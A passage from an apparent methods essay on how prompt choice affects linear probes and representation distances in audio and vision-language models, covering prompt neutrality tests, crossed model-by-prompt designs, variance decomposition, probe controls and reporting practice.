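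Billa's most striking example of unused information also comes from Ultravox. A probe at the final layer was 55.7 percent accurate at identifying which of six emotions an actor was expressing, while the model's own answers were only 17.3 percent accurate. Billa then used LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights, to train the language model to answer the emotion question. The probe's accuracy rose to 63.2 percent and that of the answers to 61.8 percent.

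But the probe and the answers used different prompts. The base model's .557 also appears in the main results, where Ultravox received only the audio in its template. To get answers, Billa added a system message that described the model as an expert speech analyst and told it to prioritize what it heard. Billa followed the audio with a question about the speaker's emotion, six choices and an instruction to answer in a fixed format. The system message came before the audio, so it could also change the hidden states of the audio tokens.

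The probe therefore read emotion from states extracted with a prompt that didn't ask about it, whereas the model failed when the prompt did ask. A more direct comparison would probe the base model's states under the emotion question. If the probe still scored about .557, the information would have been readable in the same run that produced the wrong answers. If it scored close to chance, the apparent gap between the probe and the answers would be due to the change of prompt.

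A score close to chance seems unlikely, since asking about an attribute usually makes it more prominent. The long system message and list of choices could still make emotion harder to read from an average over all positions. That average could also differ from the state at the final input position.

The answers may also have scored low partly because the base model was strongly biased toward one label. It answered "neutral" for most recordings, and the test set contained 167 recordings of each emotion, so giving the same answer every time would score 16.7 percent.

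The improvements after LoRA training are less vulnerable to this problem. Billa used the same emotion prompt for the answers before and after training, and if the extraction prompt also stayed the same, a difference in prompts can't explain the probe's improvement. That improvement of 7.5 points may be an underestimate, because the new weights were trained to respond to a question about emotion and the extraction prompt didn't contain one.

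The same limitation applies to the finding that emotion training left speaker accuracy almost unchanged, at .135 compared with .137. That finding covers only the hidden states extracted with the minimal prompt. Training may have changed how the model represents speakers when it receives the full emotion question.

### The distance between multimodal states and text

The choice of prompt could affect Billa's distance to text, W, more than any other result. Billa measured W at layer 16, after the prompt had entered the language model. The multimodal states came from inputs that used a chat format and, in four of the five models, included a request for a description. The text baselines came from bare transcripts and captions.

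The derivation assumes that the text context c is the same on both sides. If the contexts differ, the measured distance also includes the effect of that difference.

For example, suppose two text states are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the matching audio states would be identical under the same prompt. If the audio prompt adds (3, 4) to both audio states, they become (3, 4) and (5, 4), and the Wasserstein distance between audio and text rises from 0 to 5. So a shift that is harmless for Billa's retrained probes can seriously distort the distance.

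The prompt could also reduce the distance by moving the multimodal states toward the text states. Without a comparison under matched prompts, we can't tell how much of W comes from the picture or sound.

This difficulty is smaller for the two Prismatic models because they share a prompt and a text baseline. Their distances were 50.4 with DINOv2 and 47.9 with SigLIP, which differ by only about 5 percent even though alignment at the adapter differed greatly. This may be because the missing prompt on the text side adds a similar amount to both distances, or because the language model has already made the two kinds of image states more alike by layer 16.

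Billa lists Llama-3.1-8B as the text baseline for the speech models, but Qwen2-Audio uses a Qwen language model. If 38.9 is the distance between states from these two unrelated models, it has no clear meaning, and matching the prompts would not fix this.

The estimate of L may also depend on the prompt, because L measures how a token's log probability changes with the representation. On LibriSpeech, the estimate was 9.08 for Ultravox and 0.49 for Qwen2-Audio. The request in Qwen2-Audio's input could account for part of that difference, as could the scale of the vectors or the models themselves.

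Billa found that removing directions in the adapter's output that had little in common with text improved the model's predictions. In Prismatic-D, this reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 11.1 percent. The prompt can't affect the adapter outputs used to find these directions, but it can affect whether removing them helps. For example, discarding information about a speaker's voice might improve a transcript but make it impossible to answer a question about the speaker.

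### What the pooling control covers

Billa tested whether averaging over the text tokens had distorted the probe results. For Ultravox, Billa repeated the probes at layer 16 and the final layer, averaging only the audio tokens, on LibriSpeech, CREMA-D and ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, and most changes were below 1 point.

The similar scores are useful evidence that averaging over all positions was adequate for Ultravox's probes. An early explanation in the paper was that information about the audio had spread to the text tokens, so averaging over all positions would capture more of it. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but they could also be similar because the audio tokens dominate the average.

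The control provides less evidence about prompts, because Ultravox's input had no description request to remove and any template text before the audio could still affect the audio tokens. Billa didn't report the same test for Qwen2-Audio or the vision models, and didn't recalculate the distance to text from audio tokens alone.

The results also differed between the main analysis and the control when both averaged over all positions. Final-layer accuracy on ESC-50 was .581 in the main results and .613 in the control, and lexical accuracy on LibriSpeech was .535 and .573, respectively. These differences are larger than any effect of changing the averaging method, so small differences in the main table need some caution too.

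### Billa's likely reply

Billa could reasonably say that the probes don't need identical prompts, because each model had its own probes, trained on standardized states in which every number had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardizing removes a constant shift and any separate rescaling of the numbers. Billa could add that speaker accuracy fell even without a description request, and that the two vision models in the controlled comparison had the same text.

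This is a good defence of the claim that the attributes remained readable, because a test under one minimal prompt is enough to establish that. But it doesn't answer the objection to the distance, which was measured separately and so isn't corrected by standardizing the states for a probe. It also doesn't show that the same amount of speaker information would be lost under another prompt.

The appendix compares two ways of averaging but no alternative prompts. Billa released the code and ran all the experiments on a single graphics card, so extracting the states again with another prompt should take little compute.

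*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) later supported the general claim about unused information with better-matched inputs. It tested four audio models on recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different tones of voice. The study used matched prompts to extract hidden states and to get answers, kept each model's official chat template, and took a majority vote over several wordings of the question.

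To examine the hidden states at the answer position, they applied the model's own output layer at each depth and compared its scores for words such as "question" and "statement". The correct category was clearly readable in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and dataset. They also compared the answers under three conditions and calculated

recovery = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

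where each term is the share of examples of a category that the model recognizes, and the cue states the speaker's tone in words. For example, scores of 0.25 with the transcript, 0.45 with audio and 0.85 with the cue would give a recovery of one-third. In 7 of the 11 combinations, the category was readable but the audio helped less than the written cue. This is close to Billa's claim, without the change of prompt between the probe and the answer.

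In Phi-4-multimodal, however, emotion was already poorly represented when the audio vectors reached the language model, at least when the words were controlled. So "present but unused" describes a common failure in these tests but not every failure.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, also found large gaps between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of answers. They connected each of five audio encoders to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B. With a small version of Whisper, a probe on the encoder's output identified musical instruments with 97 percent accuracy, while the complete model chose the correct option only 14 percent of the time. On CREMA-D, the probe scored 59 percent and the complete model 28 percent.

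They then froze the model and retrained only the output weights for the option letters, using hidden states from the last position before the answer. Accuracy rose by 30 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder. This shows that the information could be read from the hidden states while the question was in the prompt, which Billa's emotion probe did not establish. It doesn't show that the original model was using the information, because training these weights is much like training a linear probe.

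The evidence on speaker identity is more mixed. Jo and colleagues divided the average distance between different speakers saying the same words by the average distance between different sentences from the same speaker. With their small Whisper encoder, this ratio rose from 0.841 at the encoder to 0.897 at the language model's output, so speaker differences did not shrink relative to differences in words. This doesn't directly contradict Billa, because the ratio can rise even if a probe becomes less accurate at naming speakers. But the sharp loss in Qwen2-Audio may be specific to that model, its training or its prompt, and may not happen whenever a language model processes speech.

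## How can a researcher test whether a prompt was neutral?

A researcher can replace the prompt with other reasonable prompts and check whether the conclusion stays the same. If it does, the prompt was neutral for that conclusion, even if the hidden states changed. Neutrality depends on the measurement, so "Describe this image." might be neutral for the claim that a model encodes colour, but not for the claim that it encodes colour better than another model does.

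In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) ran a small test of this kind. They trained linear probes to predict people's ratings of photographs from the average hidden state of the text tokens. For Qwen3-VL-2B, they compared a plain request to assess the image's aesthetics with three alternatives: a request for only a number, a request that listed the attributes, and "Describe the weather today in one sentence." The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and human scores for four of the 12 ratings, where 1 is perfect.

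| Rating | Plain request | Number only | Listed attributes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | .725 | .721 | .724 | .718 |
| Colour harmony | .516 | .510 | .518 | .531 |
| Symmetry | .315 | .312 | .314 | .331 |
| Motion blur | .165 | .142 | .176 | .167 |

The ratings were about equally readable under all four prompts, so the plain request was neutral for the claim that the model encodes them. It also seems neutral for the claim that Qwen3-VL-2B encodes the overall score better than DINOv3, an image-only model that scored .666 at best.

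A ranking of the Qwen models by size is less reliable. With the plain request, the 4B model beat the 2B model on colour harmony by .523 to .516, but the weather request raised the 2B model's score to .531. Ryu and Yanaka tried the alternative requests only on the 2B model, so the 4B model's score might have risen with them too.

Each score also comes from the best layer for that prompt. For the overall score, the best layers were 5, 12, 25 and 7. A claim about where in the network this information peaks could therefore depend on the prompt, and scores at a fixed layer might differ more between prompts than the table suggests.

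### Choosing the prompts

The researcher first has to decide which prompts count as reasonable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate texts, treats this as a decision about what the study measures. Paraphrases that change the task exaggerate the effect of wording, and nearly identical ones hide it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, content and answer format.

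For generic descriptions, "What is in this picture?" is a fair alternative to "Describe this image.", while "What species is this?" is a different task. The species question can still overturn some conclusions. If a probe can read the species under just one prompt, the claim that the model doesn't encode species at all is false.

A full test also needs prompts that nobody would use in the main study, because they help to explain a difference.

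| Prompt | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| No typed request, where the model allows it | That the result depends on having a request |
| Placeholder with the same number of tokens | That extra length or a shifted position caused the change |
| Random words | That any added words would have had the same effect |
| Several generic paraphrases | That the result depends on one wording |
| Task prompt for the studied attribute | That the generic prompts all made the attribute harder to read |
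| Task prompt for an unrelated attribute | That any specific question would have had the same effect |

Tokenizers differ, so the researcher has to match the placeholder's length separately for each model. The random words matter because they sometimes worked as well as relevant prompts in Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's text-only tests.

Paraphrasing a prompt can change a measurement without changing the conclusion. When Salazar and colleagues swapped the text tokens' states between photographs, 92.9 percent of answers to "Where is the {A} in relation to the {B}?" followed the swapped states. When "with respect to" replaced "in relation to", 87.1 percent did. The text tokens were still the main route for the information, so the wording was neutral for that conclusion.

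Agreement among the generic prompts isn't enough to show that they are neutral, because they may all leave out the same thing. Kishore gives a similar example, in which simulated ratings from 12 prompt-model pairs were combined. The combined ratings were reliable and agreed well with human ratings, but they favoured longer answers, and none of the reliability or agreement measures revealed this. Five description prompts could likewise agree with one another and all make a bird's species hard to read from the hidden states. The task prompt for species is included to detect this.

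The researcher should average the hidden states of the image tokens and text tokens separately for each prompt. In an ordinary causal model with the image first, the image tokens' states should be the same whichever prompt follows the image, as they were when Zhang and colleagues kept the input length fixed. If they differ, the likely causes are rounding, a change in the text before the image, or a mistake in the code. A difference that appears only in the text tokens can't come from a change in the image tokens.

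### Crossing the prompts with the models

Every model should receive every prompt, with the same images, training and test split, and probe settings. If model A receives one prompt and model B another, the researcher can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the prompts.

The following numbers are invented. They show the accuracy of probes retrained for each model and prompt.

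| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .80 | .76 | .71 | .757 |
| Model B | .77 | .78 | .79 | .780 |
| Average | .785 | .770 | .750 | .768 |

A researcher who used only prompt 1 would conclude that model A encodes the attribute better, by .03, while one who used only prompt 3 would conclude that model B does, by .08. None of the three prompts is neutral for ranking the models, although all three may be neutral for testing whether both models encode the attribute.

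To see how much of the variation comes from each source, the researcher can write each score as

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average, and the prompt effect is the prompt's average minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of the score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. For model A with prompt 1, the overall average plus the two effects is .768 − .012 + .017 = .773. The actual score is .80, so the interaction is .027.

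Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all six scores gives the shares:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .00082 | 16% |
| Prompt | .00123 | 24% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | .00303 | 60% |

The prompt effect alone would not change the ranking, since it raises or lowers both models' scores equally. The interaction between prompt and model reverses the ranking.

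With only one score per combination, the measured interaction also includes chance variation, such as from which images ended up in the test set. Repeating the probes with several divisions of the data lets a researcher separate a real interaction from chance. If the difference between the models typically varied by only .005 between divisions, chance would be a poor explanation for a swing from .03 in favour of A to .08 in favour of B.

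These shares describe only the three prompts tested. To generalize to other prompts, a researcher also has to allow for the luck of having chosen these three. A standard estimate of the model's own variance is

(model mean square − interaction mean square) / number of prompts

A mean square is the sum of squares divided by the number of independent comparisons, which is one for the models and two for the interaction. The estimate is (.00082 − .00152) / 3, which is negative, so researchers would usually set it to zero. Model B's higher average is therefore no evidence that it would usually score higher with new prompts.

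### A crossed design in practice

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran the same prompts on multiple text-only models to examine a probe for "evaluation awareness", whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. The probe's direction is the average hidden state under prompts that announce a test minus the average under prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six descriptions of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and followed each description with the same task text. Noël then tested how well the resulting probes separated 400 other texts labelled as tests or ordinary use.

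Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in scores, and most of the rest came from how each model responded to each prompt.

More test items hardly help in this situation. If the only error is the interaction, the reliability of a ranking based on k prompts is

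reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / k)

where each V is a variance. If the interaction's variance is four times the model's, the reliability is 0.2 with one prompt and 0.8 with 16. Noël used a longer version that also includes test items. With one prompt and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompts to 0.541.

The prompt probably matters less in most studies of images than it did in Noël's study, where the prompts were whole paragraphs and defined the probe's direction as well as the conditions for extracting the states. Noël's main result also comes from four models in one family. In another family, OLMo-2, the model accounted for 13.1 percent of the variance.

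### What averaging over prompts can hide

Averaging scores over several prompts makes a comparison depend less on one wording, but it can hide an interaction between model and prompt. In the invented example, model B's average is .023 higher than model A's, and a reader who sees only the averages would not know that model A scored higher under prompt 1.

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) averaged over five prompts in a study of concreteness (how directly a word refers to something people can perceive) and imagery (how easily it brings a picture to mind). They gave each model about 2,100 words, either alone or with a blank image, random noise or a matching photograph, and trained probes to predict human ratings of the words from the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probes predicted the ratings less accurately when the word came with a photograph.

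Jiang and colleagues plot the average probe score at each layer with a band for its standard deviation, but don't give the standard deviation as a number. The band combines ten divisions of the data with five prompts, so it doesn't separate the prompts' effect from chance. A better plot would show one line per prompt, each averaged over the ten divisions.

The design has two further limits as a test of neutrality. All five prompts ask for the rating that the probe predicts, so comparing them tests only the wording of a task prompt, not generic requests. The team also randomly assigned up to five photographs per word to the five prompts, so when the inputs are photographs, a difference between two prompts could come partly from the pictures.

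Jiang and colleagues averaged image and text tokens separately, which makes the results easier to interpret. They then averaged the two results to get a combined vector, so the text has half the weight no matter how few text tokens there are. In an ordinary average over all positions, the text might have less than a tenth of the weight.

When Jiang and colleagues tested the models' written answers, they tried five wordings of an added instruction that told Qwen2.5-VL not to let an irrelevant image affect its rating. For low-imagery words shown with ImageNet photographs, the average error on the seven-point scale fell by 0.11 across the five wordings. The reductions for the individual wordings were 0.37, −0.05, 0.00, −0.17 and 0.39, where a negative number means the error rose. One wording clearly made the ratings worse and two had almost no effect, although Jiang and colleagues describe the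 gains as robust to wording.

An interaction can also occur between prompts and images. Suppose that a probe classifies only the first of two images correctly under one prompt and only the second under another. Its accuracy is 50 percent both times, although both predictions changed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measures this in models' answers with

interaction fraction = 1 − (variation in the average score / variation in individual scores)

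In this example, the average doesn't vary, so the fraction is 1. If one prompt were better by the same amount for every image, the fraction would be 0. The same calculation would work for a probe's predictions.

### Probe controls

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the hidden states, so researchers need controls for the probe as well as the prompt. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should score at chance on new images. If it scores higher, the training and test data may overlap, for instance because the same photograph appears in both.

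Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a stricter version for probes of words. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorizing words. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe accuracy of .85 with real labels and .60 with random ones gives a selectivity of .25. For images, a researcher could assign a random label to each bird species and test the probe on new photographs of those species.

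The random-label score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this score dropped substantially in a model with random weights. A prompt that makes species easier to tell apart could therefore raise both the real-label and random-label scores and leave the selectivity unchanged, so it is best to report both.

Selectivity can also vary by position. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned random answer letters to visual questions and compared two positions in five versions of a vision-language model. In every version, selectivity was above 25 percentage points at one position and below 10 at the other.

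A researcher needs to run the controls under every prompt, because the prompt can change the score of a meaningless probe. Noël found two prompt formats in another study's published code, one using the system message and the other the user's turn. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 0.211. Directions built from scrambled labels averaged 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other. The model seemed to have a real signal when compared with the 0.148 average, and almost none when compared with 0.206.

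Random labels can't reveal a shortcut in the real labels. Noël separated the test texts from the ordinary ones almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is guessing) just by counting their words. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that simple colour statistics perfectly separated the safe images from the unsafe ones in MMSafeAware, a set of safety questions. Researchers should therefore also test a simple classifier that uses only the raw text or pixels.

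When the request varies between inputs, the researcher should also replace the picture with a blank one. Zhang and colleagues did this with pairs of harmless and harmful requests about the same photograph. A probe still scored 0.9645 without the photograph, so the wording alone was almost enough to predict the label. If every picture has the same prompt, a probe can't use the wording to predict the label.

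### Cost and the number of prompts

The test usually requires modest computation because the model only reads the input and doesn't write an answer. Testing ten prompts on five models with 1,000 images takes 50,000 passes. Noël's main experiments, with ten small models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Large models and high-resolution pictures require more computation, but when the image comes before the request, software can process the image once and reuse the result for every request.

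Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases for a stable estimate of the prompt's effect, and Noël calculates that about nine or ten prompts would give a reliable ranking under favourable assumptions. Repeating the same prompt adds almost no information, because a model's hidden states for a given input are the same each time apart from rounding.

A small pilot can show whether a full test is worthwhile. Messing recommends testing every combination of factors on a small sample, then spending the budget on whichever factor causes the most variation, which may not be the prompt. In Messing's analysis of answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts, and the prompt accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance. These figures concern written answers, so a study of hidden states would need its own pilot.

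### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

A researcher who tests many prompts risks picking the one that gives the most attractive result, even without intending to mislead. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to trying statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model classifying a set of texts estimated that 37.1 percent of them opposed abortion with one plausible prompt and 53.9 percent with another, while the true figure was 67.5 percent.

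Choosing the best prompt for each model also affects the ranking, though it may seem fairer. In the invented example, model A would rank first, by .80 to .79, although model B has the higher average. Using the best prompt is sensible if the researcher wants to measure how readable an attribute can become, but the researcher should select it on one set of images and report its score on another.

The best protection is to write down, before extracting any states, the prompts, the main measurement and the result that would count as a changed conclusion. For example, a researcher might decide that a ranking holds only if the same model wins by at least .02 under every generic prompt. A non-significant difference between prompts is weaker evidence of neutrality, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) recommends publishing the results for every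 model and prompt tried.

### What to report

Small details that papers rarely mention can affect the result more than the choice of model does. Noël wrote 12 versions of the extraction code that all fitted a published description. They differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance. In the same project, a change in how a file stored line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

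Another researcher would need at least this information to repeat an extraction:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Full rendered input | The exact text the model received, including every template marker |
| System message | "You are a helpful assistant.", added by the template |
| Order | System message, image, request |
| End of the input | The tokens that open the assistant's turn, included |
| Positions | Image tokens only, without the markers around them |
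| Layer | Output of layer 20, counting the first layer as 1 |
| Pooling | Mean over positions, with no padding tokens |
| Model and number format | The exact version of the weights, in bf16 |
| Scores | Every combination of model and prompt, with the probe controls for each |

Publishing the token numbers of one complete input for each model would settle most questions about the first four items.
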